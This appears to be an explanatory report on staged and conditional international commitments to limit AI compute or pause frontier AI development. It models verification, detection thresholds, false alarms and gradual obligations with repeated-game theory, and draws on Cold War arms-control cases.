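# Staged and conditional commitments to limit AI compute or pause AI development when compliance cannot be verified

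## Reciprocal promises that no outsider can check

Staged and conditional commitments are promises that rivals keep in steps, or keep only as long as others keep theirs. Rivals use them when no court could enforce an ordinary contract. For example, two armies might withdraw from a border district village by village, each waiting to see the other go. In artificial intelligence, a company or government promises to limit the computing power behind its AI systems, or to pause development of more capable ones, provided that its competitors do the same. Most of the relevant work happens in buildings that competitors cannot enter, and there may be no judge or inspector able to establish who kept the promise.

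More than 1,200 employees of the companies building the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems signed a statement in 2026 asking the US government to help create the means for a coordinated slowdown, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own.

### What a compute cap and a development pause require

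Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI developer uses. A compute cap limits the computing power a party may own, or may use to train or run AI systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes caps on the total number of arithmetical operations in a piece of work, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), from caps on processing speed, measured in FLOP per second.

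In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that limits both the total computation used in training and the speed of unmonitored hardware. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The speed limit reinforces the limit on totals because sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a banned run of 10²⁴ would take about two years on the largest permitted unmonitored cluster. The cap would already prohibit a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of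 the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A development pause is a promise to stop or delay some defined AI work, such as a training run, for a time or until a condition is met. Pauses differ in what they stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) implements its pause through a cap that prohibits any training run above a critical amount of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two leading powers, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and its pause stops only the capability research. The stock of chips keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's illustrative figures, so without a cap on chip ownership, a developer can comply fully with the pause and still end it with far more hardware than it had at the start.

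The parties also have to say when the promise ends. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START), between the United States and the Soviet Union, ran for fifteen years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares a fixed term like START's with endings tied to events, such as the creation of a global AI development project. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). With an ending like this, somebody has to judge whether the milestone has been reached, and the parties may disagree.

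Treaties of this kind combine obligations to act with obligations to refrain, and the difference matters greatly when the parties don't trust each other. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to locate its large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, and it would scrap old chips only under supervision, with a certificate of destruction. Obligations like these can be completed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships its signatories had to scrap. Scrapping was permanent, so the other navies kept the benefit whatever happened to the treaty afterwards.

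The training ban in the same draft is an obligation to refrain. A government that has kept it for 300 days can break it on the 301st, because it still has all its chips and researchers. The ban is also harder to verify than the scrapping of a ship, which inspectors can confirm by visiting the breaker's yard once. They could not establish in a single visit whether a government carried out a forbidden training run somewhere on its territory this year.

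Compute caps and development pauses mostly require parties to refrain from doing something. Under an ownership cap, a party can finish getting rid of the chips above the limit, but it must then continue to refrain from buying more. A pause consists entirely of refraining. If it later collapses, the delay still has some value because those months passed without the forbidden work. Part of that gain is lost, however, because the developer resumes with the larger stock of chips it built up in the meantime.

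### Why neither rival restrains itself alone

A party that pauses alone loses some or all of its lead and may gain little safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan starts from the same gap but estimates twelve months. The difference comes from diffusion. A follower makes part of its progress by learning from the leader, so it has less to learn as it catches up with a leader who has stopped. Both figures are estimates, and Gan's rests on a scenario with assumed values, but in both cases the lead is gone within about a year.

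If both sides stop, neither falls behind the other, and both avoid some of the danger and expense of the race. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each country keep its deterrent. The companies' proposals that autumn depended on mutual action for much the same reason.

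All this assumes that each party would rather see everyone restrained than everyone racing. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, and Gan takes the national payoffs as given. A developer that expects to win outright, or that thinks the danger is slight, may prefer to race, and then no ordering of promises will help. Staged and conditional promises address a narrower problem, in which both parties want the bargain but neither trusts the other to keep it.

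In a numerical example of that problem, two developers choose each month whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is Developer A's payoff for the month and the second is Developer B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and only their pattern matters. Restraint lowers the payoff of the party that practises it by c = 2 and raises the other party's by b = 3. If both restrain, each gains 3 − 2 = 1, and if neither does, each gains nothing. If only one restrains, it loses 2 and the other gains 3. Adding 2 to every payoff produces the table without changing how the choices compare.

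If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A by 2 in both cases, so A would race even if it knew that B would restrain. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected.

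That can change because the same choice comes up again next month. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff one month from now relative to the same payoff today. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next month is worth 2.7 now. A developer that fears bankruptcy or expects the decisive breakthrough within weeks has a low δ, so threats about next year will have little effect on it.

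### Who performs first

In ordinary commerce, one side can keep its promise first without trusting the other, because a court can compel the other to keep its own. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that where no common power can do this, whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow.

Suppose A and B agree to take turns, with A restraining itself in January while B is free to race, and B restraining itself in February while A is free to race. If both keep the agreement, A gets 0 and then 5, B gets 5 and then 0, and each ends with 5 (leaving discounting aside). Both are better off than if they had raced for two months, which would have given each of them 4. But by the first of February, B already has its 5, and A cannot undo its January restraint. Restraint now gives B 0 and racing gives it 2, so B races and finishes with 7, while A finishes with 2. A can foresee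 this in December, so it doesn't restrain itself in January, and both race throughout and end with 4.

A party's exposure is what it loses if it performs its current step and the other party does not. For A, the exposure from going first was 4 − 2 = 2. Having both developers restrain in the same month does not remove this exposure, because each has to choose without knowing what the other is doing. This is the situation in the table above, and racing still leaves each 2 better off than restraining.

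Real agreements have the same weak point even when they set a common deadline. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to declare and consolidate their chips. A government that did so in the first week would show its rival where its computing power is, then wait about sixteen weeks to find out whether the rival intended to do the same.

### What the parties can see and what they can prove

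Whether A can respond to what B does in February depends on what A learns and what it can show to others. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore emphasized this distinction in their theory of incomplete contracts. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains the theory using the example of a power plant built beside a coal mine. The plant and the mine may both know what it costs to dig cleaner coal, but if a court cannot establish that cost, a contract that ties the price to it is of little use. The cost is observable, because the parties know it, but not verifiable, because an outsider cannot establish it. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* distinguishes this case from one in which a party's action is hidden even from its partner.

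Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied that shared knowledge can be turned into proof. In their scheme, as Hart presents it, the mine's manager announces a cost, say 10. The plant may challenge this and claim that the true figure is 6. If it does, the manager pays a large fine and must decide whether to supply coal at 8, halfway between the two figures. If she supplies, she reveals that she lied, since she would lose 2 at a true cost of 10, and the plant collects her fine. If she declines, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. Honesty is therefore the best course for both of them, and the judge doesn't need to know the true cost of the coal.

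Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, and suspects that people are not rational enough to use one. AI rivals face a more basic obstacle because somebody has to collect the fines. Two companies under one legal system might arrange that, but the United States and China have no court above them to enforce payment.

A promise of restraint works best when compliance is both observable and verifiable. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and third countries can use its findings to judge who has complied. Proof of a violation lets these countries join in punishing the violator, though it does not guarantee punishment.

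Often the parties can see a breach that they cannot prove. For example, an intelligence service may learn from an informant that a rival laboratory has begun a forbidden training run. The rival denies it, and the service's government, though certain, cannot publish the evidence without exposing the informant. Scher and colleagues rely on this kind of knowledge when they allow for independent American and Chinese intelligence work alongside the treaty's joint technical body. They call it verification, but in contract theorists' terms, a finding that only Washington can see is observable but not verifiable.

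Even more often, the parties have only noisy or late signals. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Finding a data centre also does not show whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. With such signals, a party may miss a defection or get a false alarm, in which the rival seems to have defected but kept its promise.

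The detection probability q is the chance that the other party notices a defection in one month before the next month begins. If q is one in four, a developer that races every month against a restrained rival can expect to do so for four months on average before the rival notices. It gets 5 a month instead of the 3 it would have got from honest restraint, so it gains 8 extra in total. Timing matters separately, because the injured party has a limited response window, the time in which it can act before the defector's advantage becomes decisive, and even an accurate report is no use to it after that.

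Some breaches go unobserved. A better training algorithm may begin as an idea shared by a few people, and it needs no building that a satellite could photograph. Scher and colleagues would look for forbidden research through interviews, whistleblowers and espionage. They find it somewhat reassuring that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do such research.

Some ways of enforcing a promise work under more of these conditions than others. A contractual penalty works only if an outsider can verify the breach. Splitting an obligation into steps, or making it conditional on the rival's conduct, requires only that the injured party see the breach, because that party can punish it by refusing to continue. Noise weakens these arrangements, since one false alarm can end a bargain that both sides were keeping. A threat to respond does not deter a breach that will never be detected,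 so the remaining protection comes mostly from obligations already completed, such as the destruction of chips that a developer could otherwise have used to train a model in secret.

Compliance with a limit on AI capability can also become harder to check over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 370 in three years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find a facility with 10,000 H100s but may miss anything smaller. Two governments could therefore sign a limit on capability that each can monitor, keep to it for three years, and then be unable to tell whether the other is still complying.

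## How much the parties must be able to see

Two rivals can deter each other from breaching even if each would miss most of the other's breaches in any given month. A breach is not worthwhile if its gain is smaller than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss that follows. The thresholds below are this report's own calculations. They use the running example, in which restraint lowers a developer's payoff by c = 2 a month and raises its rival's by b = 3. The discount factor is δ = 0.95 a month, so a payoff a year away is worth 54 per cent of the same payoff today.

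### When the threat of ending the bargain is enough

Suppose both developers restrain themselves until one of them notices a defection, and both then race permanently, starting the next month. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. It is the harshest threat available to them, because neither developer can leave the other worse off than it is when both race. If this threat fails to deter cheating, milder ones will fail too.

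Let A consider racing for a single month. It saves the cost of restraint, 2, whether or not B notices. With probability q B does notice, and A then loses b − c = 1 in every later month, because both are racing when they could both have been restrained. A loss of 1 a month that starts next month is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … today, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ), or 19 in the example. The expected loss is therefore 19q, and in general restraint holds if

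c ≤ q(b − c)δ/(1 − δ).

With the example's numbers, this condition becomes 2 ≤ 19q, so q must be at least about 0.105, which means that a party that notices roughly one defection in ten within the month can deter its rival.

The threshold is the same if A cheats every month until B notices. Relative to the racing payoff, honest restraint is worth 1 a month, or 20 in total. A permanent cheater gets 3 a month until B notices and nothing after that. This is also worth 20 if q is 0.105, but about 31 if q is 0.05 and only about 10 if q is 0.25. The developer in the earlier example gained an extra 8 by racing for four months before its rival noticed, but it lost more than that when its rival stopped showing restraint.

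At q = 0, the right-hand side of the condition is zero whatever δ is. A cheats because no response can depend on conduct that nobody sees, so its future is the same whether it cheats or not. Patience can make up for weak detection (at δ = 0.99, a q of 0.02 is enough) but not for none at all. Restraint also fails if δ is below c/b, which is two-thirds here, even if the other party notices every defection.

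### False alarms

Real monitoring also produces false alarms. Let f be the chance of an alarm in a month in which both parties complied, and q, as before, the chance of one in a month in which a party defected. The bargain is now worth less, because it will end by mistake sooner or later. Call its value V, again measured from the racing payoff. This month brings 1, and with probability 1 − f the bargain survives into the next month, when it is worth V again:

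V = 1 + δ(1 − f)V.

V falls from 20 with no false alarms to about 14.5 with a false alarm in 2 per cent of months. False alarms therefore remove more than a quarter of the value of cooperation, even though neither party cheats. Half of such bargains would collapse within about three years.

Defecting raises the chance of an alarm from f to q, so it costs the defector δ(q − f)V. Setting this against the gain of c and rearranging gives

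q ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)) + f × b/(b − c).

The part before the plus sign is the old threshold of 0.105. False alarms add 3f, or 0.06, which raises the required q to about 0.165. They reduce the value of the future that a cheater puts at risk. An honest party also risks losing that future to a false alarm, so honesty protects it less.

As δ approaches 1, the required q falls towards 3f but not below it. In this example, an alarm must therefore be at least three times as likely after a breach as after good behaviour, however patient the parties are. If false alarms came in more than about 30 per cent of months, even certain detection would not be enough at δ = 0.95.

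### Late discovery

Suppose now that cheating always comes to light, but only after L months. The cheater collects 3 a month for L months, then both race. That is worth b(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ), and honest restraint is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

δ^L ≥ c/b.

At δ = 0.95, L can be at most about 7.9 months. Honesty is worth 20, while cheating is worth 18.1 if it is discovered after seven months and 20.2 if it is discovered after eight.

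| Discount factor per month | Lowest q, no false alarms | Lowest q, 2% false alarms | Longest delay, months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.165 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 40 |

At the threshold of q = 0.105, a rival takes about nine and a half months on average to notice cheating, which is longer than the 7.9 months that the delay formula allows. The two figures differ because the cheater doesn't know when it will be caught. A cheater that might be caught in the first month, when it has gained little and has nearly all of the future to lose, is worse off than one that knows it has eight safe months. Monitoring with a fixed, known lag therefore deters cheating less than monitoring that is equally slow on average but unpredictable.

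L is the time until the injured party responds, which it may do some time after discovering the cheating. The formula also assumes that the response puts both parties where they would have been had they raced from the start. If seven months of secret work gave the cheater a lead that its rival could never close, the response would come too late, and the threat of it would not deter cheating even though the calculation above implies that it would.

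### Signals that both parties see

All the formulas so far assume that an alarm is common knowledge, so both parties learn of it at once and start racing the next month. Edward Green and Robert Porter gave the classic analysis of this case in 1984, using a cartel whose firms have agreed to limit output. As the economists Athey and Bagwell explain, the firms cannot observe each other's output and see only the market price, which is a noisy signal of it. A low price may mean that a firm sold too much or just that demand was weak. In Green and Porter's model, when the price falls below an agreed level, the firms sell freely for a fixed time and then limit output again. This threat deters all cheating, so every price war is caused by weak demand. The firms know this but have to fight the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

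In 1990, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed how to calculate all the payoffs that players can achieve with signals of this kind. A signal matters only through its effect on what each player can expect from then on, so the endless game can be analyzed as a single period plus a promised future for each possible signal. The players must be willing to keep that promise. In the false-alarm example, they can expect a future worth 14.5 after a month without an alarm and 0 after an alarm.

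The parties can often do better than that by not ending the bargain after every alarm. If q is 0.5 and f is 0.02, detection is much better than it needs to be, so both developers could agree that each alarm ends the bargain with a probability of only about one in four. Neither would gain by cheating even then, and the bargain would still be worth more, about 18.3 rather than 14.5. The remaining loss is c × f/(q − f) a month, and more patience does not reduce it.

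Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin found in 1994 that even this loss can almost disappear if the signals show who cheated as well as that somebody did. Their result is a folk theorem. Folk theorems, as described in Sugaya's *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012), show that patient players can sustain any feasible payoff that is individually rational, meaning no worse for any player than what it could secure for itself. The example's payoffs show why knowing the culprit helps. In a month when both parties race, the suspect loses 1 and the pair loses 2. If instead the suspect restrains itself while the other party races, the suspect loses 3 and the other gains 2, so the pair loses only 1. This punishes the suspect three times as hard with half the joint loss. The suspect will accept the punishment only if it values the bargain that comes afterwards.

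Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that checking poor signals more often, or reacting to them faster, can make cooperation harder. They distinguished three changes that are equivalent when monitoring is perfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before accumulated information is reported. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but the other two changes hinder it if the interest rate is already low.

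An example with a noisy monthly signal (f = 0.1, q = 0.6) and no discounting shows why. If the parties respond to each bad month separately, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 0.5, so the penalty must be at least 4 to cancel the gain of 2. Innocent parties suffer that penalty in one month out of ten, so they lose an average of 0.4 a month. Suppose instead that the parties look at the signals only every second month and impose a penalty only if both months were bad. The chance of a penalty is then 0.01 for innocent parties and 0.06 for a party that cheats in one of the two months. Because cheating now raises the chance by only 0.05, the penalty must be at least 40. But innocent parties suffer it in only one two-month period out of a hundred, so they lose an average of 0.4 every two months, or 0.2 a month, which is half what they lose when each month is judged separately.

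This works only if the parties cannot see the first month's signal before they act in the second. If A learned that its first month's signal was clean, it would know that it could not be penalized for this round and would cheat in the second month. The signal therefore has to be withheld, which is hard when each party runs its own intelligence service. The penalty of 40 is also too large for the developers in the example, whose whole future cooperation is worth less than 20. They would need a discount factor of a little over 0.98. The two-month wait also adds to the delay before any response, so the method is no use when a cheater could win outright within that time.

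### Signals that only one party sees

Intelligence about a rival's laboratories is mostly private. Each side has its own informants and satellite images, and does not know what the other has seen. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) explains why the problem is much harder without common information. Suppose that B gets an alarm but believes that A always restrains itself, so the alarm must be false. If B races in response, A will probably get an alarm of its own and end a bargain that was still intact, so B does better to ignore the alarm. But if B ignores its alarms, A has no reason to restrain itself, and the grim trigger no longer works as it did when both parties saw the same thing.

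Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki published a solution in 2002, and *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) derives it for a game of the same form as the running example. Each party chooses at random whether to restrain itself, with a higher probability after a quiet month than after an alarm. It sets the two probabilities so that its rival does equally well by cheating or complying, whatever has happened before, so the rival doesn't need to guess what the other party has seen. In the notation used here, the gap between the two probabilities has to be c/(δb(q − f)), which is about 0.70/(q − f). If q is 0.9 and f is 0.02, B could restrain itself for certain after a quiet month and with a probability of about 0.2 after an alarm.

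This method needs q to exceed f by at least 0.70, when the largest possible gap is 1. With a shared signal and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, a gap of about 0.145 was enough. Patience makes almost no difference, because each choice depends only on the month before.

More elaborate strategies can work with worse signals. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private signals, provided that each player's signals can take enough different values. The players don't need to communicate. But the result assumes that they are extremely patient and can carry out very complicated strategies without a mistake, which is more than two companies or governments could be expected to do.

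There is also a limit that no cleverness gets around. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much the distribution of signals changes when a player deviates instead of complying, and for a simple alarm it is (q − f)²/(f(1 − f)). Payoff variance is how much the player's payoff varies in equilibrium, and it must be above zero because a signal that doesn't affect payoffs cannot deter anyone. Because of the square, halving the difference between q and f cuts detectability to a quarter, so δ/(1 − δ) must be four times as large to compensate. For example, δ would have to rise from 0.95 to about 0.987. The bound applies to both public and private signals, even if a neutral mediator collects every signal and advises each player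 in confidence. Pooling intelligence therefore cannot make up for having too little of it, though it can clear up confusion over who knows what.

Price-fixing cartels give some idea of how parties monitor one another when no court will enforce their agreement. Aoyagi and colleagues cite work by Harrington and Skrzypacz on the cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to share their sales figures. They also used sales between firms to transfer profits. Other cartels used a joint sales agency or an industry association to collect and pass on the figures. The members evidently did not think private impressions of each other's behaviour would be enough.

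### How people behave with imperfect signals

Aoyagi and colleagues tested the three kinds of monitoring in a laboratory at New York University with 206 subjects. Anonymous pairs, matched by computer, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9, and subjects changed partners when it ended. Some groups saw exactly what their partner had done. In the other groups, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and either both players saw both signals or each saw only the one about the partner. The expected payoffs were the same in every group. Mutual cooperation gave each player 42.2 points and mutual defection 19.8, while a player who defected on a cooperating partner got 50.2 and left the partner with 11.8.

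| | Exact information | Noisy, seen by both | Noisy, seen by one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperated, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperated again after a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share who always defected | 31% | 19% | 27% |

The first two rows cover the last four games of each session, when subjects had experience. Overall cooperation was no lower with private signals than with exact information, contrary to what theory would suggest. First-round cooperation with private signals was 26 percentage points higher than the predicted rate for people who meet only once. Subjects also matched each other's choices fairly well, doing so in 66 per cent of rounds with private signals, compared with 72 per cent with exact information.

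They managed this largely by being lenient, which here means not punishing a single bad signal. An estimated third of subjects used lenient strategies when information was exact, and about half did when it was noisy. With private signals, a fifth of them seem to have kept a running count of good and bad signals and defected only when the bad ones outnumbered the good. Hardly anyone followed the randomising method exactly. It called for a gap of 36.5 percentage points between cooperation after a good signal and after a bad one, and the subjects' average gap was 29.5. The journal version, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), concluded that these changes of strategy reduce the effect of noise on how well the players do.

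Shared noisy signals even produced more cooperation than exact information, 58 per cent against 46. Fudenberg and colleagues had found a similar rise in 2012, but these results are not enough to conclude that noise is good for cooperation. *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Frechette, 2009), an earlier experiment with a different kind of signal, found that subjects' payoffs fell as noise increased. Payoffs were below the theoretical maximum when noise was low and above it when noise was high.

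The 2015 experiment was also a fairly easy test. Applying the false-alarm formula to its payoffs, and counting either player's bad signal as an alarm, gives a required q of about 0.30, while the actual q was 0.91. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens close to the threshold, where rivals with poor intelligence would be. Subjects also knew the exact error rate. After each game they saw the complete record of both players' actions, which governments rarely see, so they could learn how often an alarm had been false.

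Talking helps parties cooperate when signals are noisy, but only if they keep talking. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler 2024), subjects who could talk before the game cooperated at very high rates at the start. That initial conversation was enough to keep cooperation high when information was exact, but when signals were noisy, cooperation stayed stable only if subjects could talk before every round. They used these conversations partly to tell each other which signals they had received.

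### The nuclear test moratorium and the Biological Weapons Convention

Two Cold War promises, neither with any inspectors, differed sharply in how much each side could see. The first was a halt to nuclear testing, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all begun by early November 1958. They had no treaty and relied on parallel public statements while they negotiated one in Geneva. An explosion in the atmosphere can be detected by its pressure waves and by radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect far from the site. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a device on 1 September. The White House reported the test the same day. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later.

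Detection was close to perfect, but it did not save the moratorium. The Soviet leadership knew that the other side would see the tests and announced them in advance. In the terms used above, c had become larger than everything the Soviet Union expected to lose, during the Berlin crisis and with new weapon designs to test. The United States had failed to see the preparation. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who objected to the decision, recalled that Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists about it in July. The Soviet Union was able to carry out more than fifty tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States had let its readiness lapse and did not return to atmospheric testing in earnest until late April 1962, almost eight months after the breach.

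Large explosions were observable during the moratorium, but small ones were much harder to detect. American scientists concluded early in 1959 that small underground explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than experts at Geneva had believed in 1958. The Los Alamos laboratory also carried out dozens of experiments during the moratorium that released nuclear energy equivalent to a few pounds of explosive at most. The US government did not count these as tests, and they stayed secret for years.

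The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At about the time it joined the convention, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a large weapons programme behind work on medicines and vaccines. By the late 1980s the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

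In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which gave Western governments a sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States raised the outbreak publicly the following year, and the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists who investigated found that explanation plausible for years, so to outsiders the alarm could well have been false. The details only came out after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

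The cheating went undiscovered for roughly sixteen years. With the payoffs of the running example, the prospect of discovery after that long would deter only a government that valued a payoff a year away at 97.5 per cent or more of the same payoff today.

The two cases differ in more than how easily violations could be detected, so they are not a controlled comparison. The Soviet Union broke both promises, so they cannot show that detection deters cheating, but they do show that it lets the other party respond. The United States could resume testing within two weeks in 1961, while for most of the 1970s and 1980s it could not respond to Biopreparat because it did not know about it. Detection may not fully explain even this difference, because the United States had already given up germ weapons unilaterally and saw little use for them. When it found out about the programme, it protested in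 private and did not rearm. Soviet planners therefore risked less from discovery than they would have under a grim trigger, and better detection might not have stopped them. The choice of cases is also biased, because a secret programme that was never exposed could not be included.

Most of what the Soviet Union gained by resuming nuclear tests in 1961 came from the size of the series it had ready to carry out before the United States could respond with its own. Faster or more sensitive detectors would barely have reduced that gain.

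## Splitting an obligation into steps

A rival gains little from any one breach if the agreement never requires much of it at once. Schelling (1980) made this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining first published in 1960. Suppose two parties each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Neither will give first, because the other could then keep its money. But if they divide the million into many small contributions and take turns giving, neither ever risks more than one. A party that stops giving saves one contribution but loses all those the other would still have made.

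Dividing an exchange into steps makes the parties deal with each other repeatedly, even if they will never do so again afterwards. Schelling also thought that rivals facing a large issue should look for minor ones to settle first, as practice, so that each could see that the other understood the value of being trusted. He noted that people often cannot observe the conduct they care about, so they may have to tie the bargain to something they can observe. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot can make payment depend on whether the candidate wins.

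### How large each step can be

The size of the steps depends on what the parties stand to gain and lose. The arithmetic below is original and uses the payoffs of the running example. Suppose the obligation is something each party can complete, such as scrapping a stock of weapons. Completing it lowers a party's own payoff by c = 2 and raises the other's by b = 3. The parties divide the obligation into monthly steps and perform each step at the same time. Each step is a fraction r of the one before. If either party skips a step, both stop for good, but what they have already scrapped stays scrapped.

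A party that skips a step of size s saves cs. It loses its net gain of b − c per unit on all the later steps, whose sizes would have been rs, r²s and so on. After discounting, that loss is (b − c)s × δr/(1 − δr). Skipping doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to

δr ≥ c/b.

With δ = 0.95, r must be at least 0.70. The steps must add up to the whole obligation, so with r = 0.70 the first step is 1 − r, or 30 per cent of it. The next two are 21 and 15 per cent, and the parties have completed more than 90 per cent after seven steps. Each party's exposure in the first month is 0.6, compared with 2 if it had to do everything at once.

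The first step can't be much bigger because too little work would be left for later. If the parties tried to do half the work in the first month, a party that skipped its share would save 1, while the remaining half, done a month later, would be worth less than 0.5 to it.

So far both parties notice every skipped step. If a party notices only with probability q, the cheater counts the loss of the later steps at q times its full value, and the condition becomes

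δr ≥ c/(c + q(b − c)).

| Chance of noticing a skipped step (q) | Lowest r | First step | Steps until 90% is done | Value to each party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% | 7 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 16% | 14 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 6% | 35 | 0.58 |
| 0.15 | 0.98 | 2% | 110 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the discounted value of the exchange, which would be 1 if the parties could trust each other to do everything in the first month. The exchange is still possible with weak monitoring, but it is slow, since 110 steps at one step a month take more than nine years.

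When q falls to about 0.105, r reaches 1. This is the same threshold as for a threat to end the bargain. The steps then never shrink, so they can't add up to a finite obligation, and no schedule works at a lower q either. Halving the steps doesn't help, because it halves both what a cheater saves and what it loses if the other party notices. Steps reduce exposure, but each party still has to be able to see whether the other has performed.

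Small steps can make cheating harder to detect. An inspector may easily notice that a rival has failed to scrap a third of its stock, yet miss a shortfall of 2 per cent. Suppose the parties notice half of all skipped steps larger than a tenth of the obligation, but never notice smaller ones. The fourth step in the 14-step schedule is about 9 per cent of the obligation, so both would skip it, and they would have little reason to perform the third. The parties could check the running total every few months, because skipped steps would soon add up to a large shortfall. But a cheater would then have longer to benefit before anyone noticed.

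### Steps that cannot be taken back

Rivals who only refrain from something don't need such a schedule if they observe each other well, because either can resume racing as soon as the other does. A navy that has scrapped its ships can't make that threat and can only refuse to scrap more.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who choose a level of cooperation in each period and can raise it or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Irreversibility helps them because neither can take back what it has already given, but it also removes the most effective punishment. The only penalty left is to withhold future increases, so there must always be more increases to withhold. In any symmetric equilibrium with some cooperation, the level therefore keeps rising and never reaches its limit. When costs and benefits are proportional to the level of cooperation,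 the paper's condition makes each increase c/(bδ) times the one before, the same ratio of 0.70 as in the running example.

The limit itself may fall short of what would be best for both players. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which cooperating at level x lowers a player's own payoff by x²/2 and raises the other's by x. Both would do best at a level of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, they can start at 0.4 and rise slowly towards 0.8, but no further. When both players make a small increase at level x, each loses about x per unit and gains 1 per unit from the other's increase, so the net gain shrinks as the level rises. Beyond 0.8, it is too small to outweigh the temptation to skip an increase. Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, and the same thing could happen there if the last weapons are the ones a government would find hardest to give up. More patient players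 get closer to the best level. For patient players, it makes little difference whether they move together or take turns.

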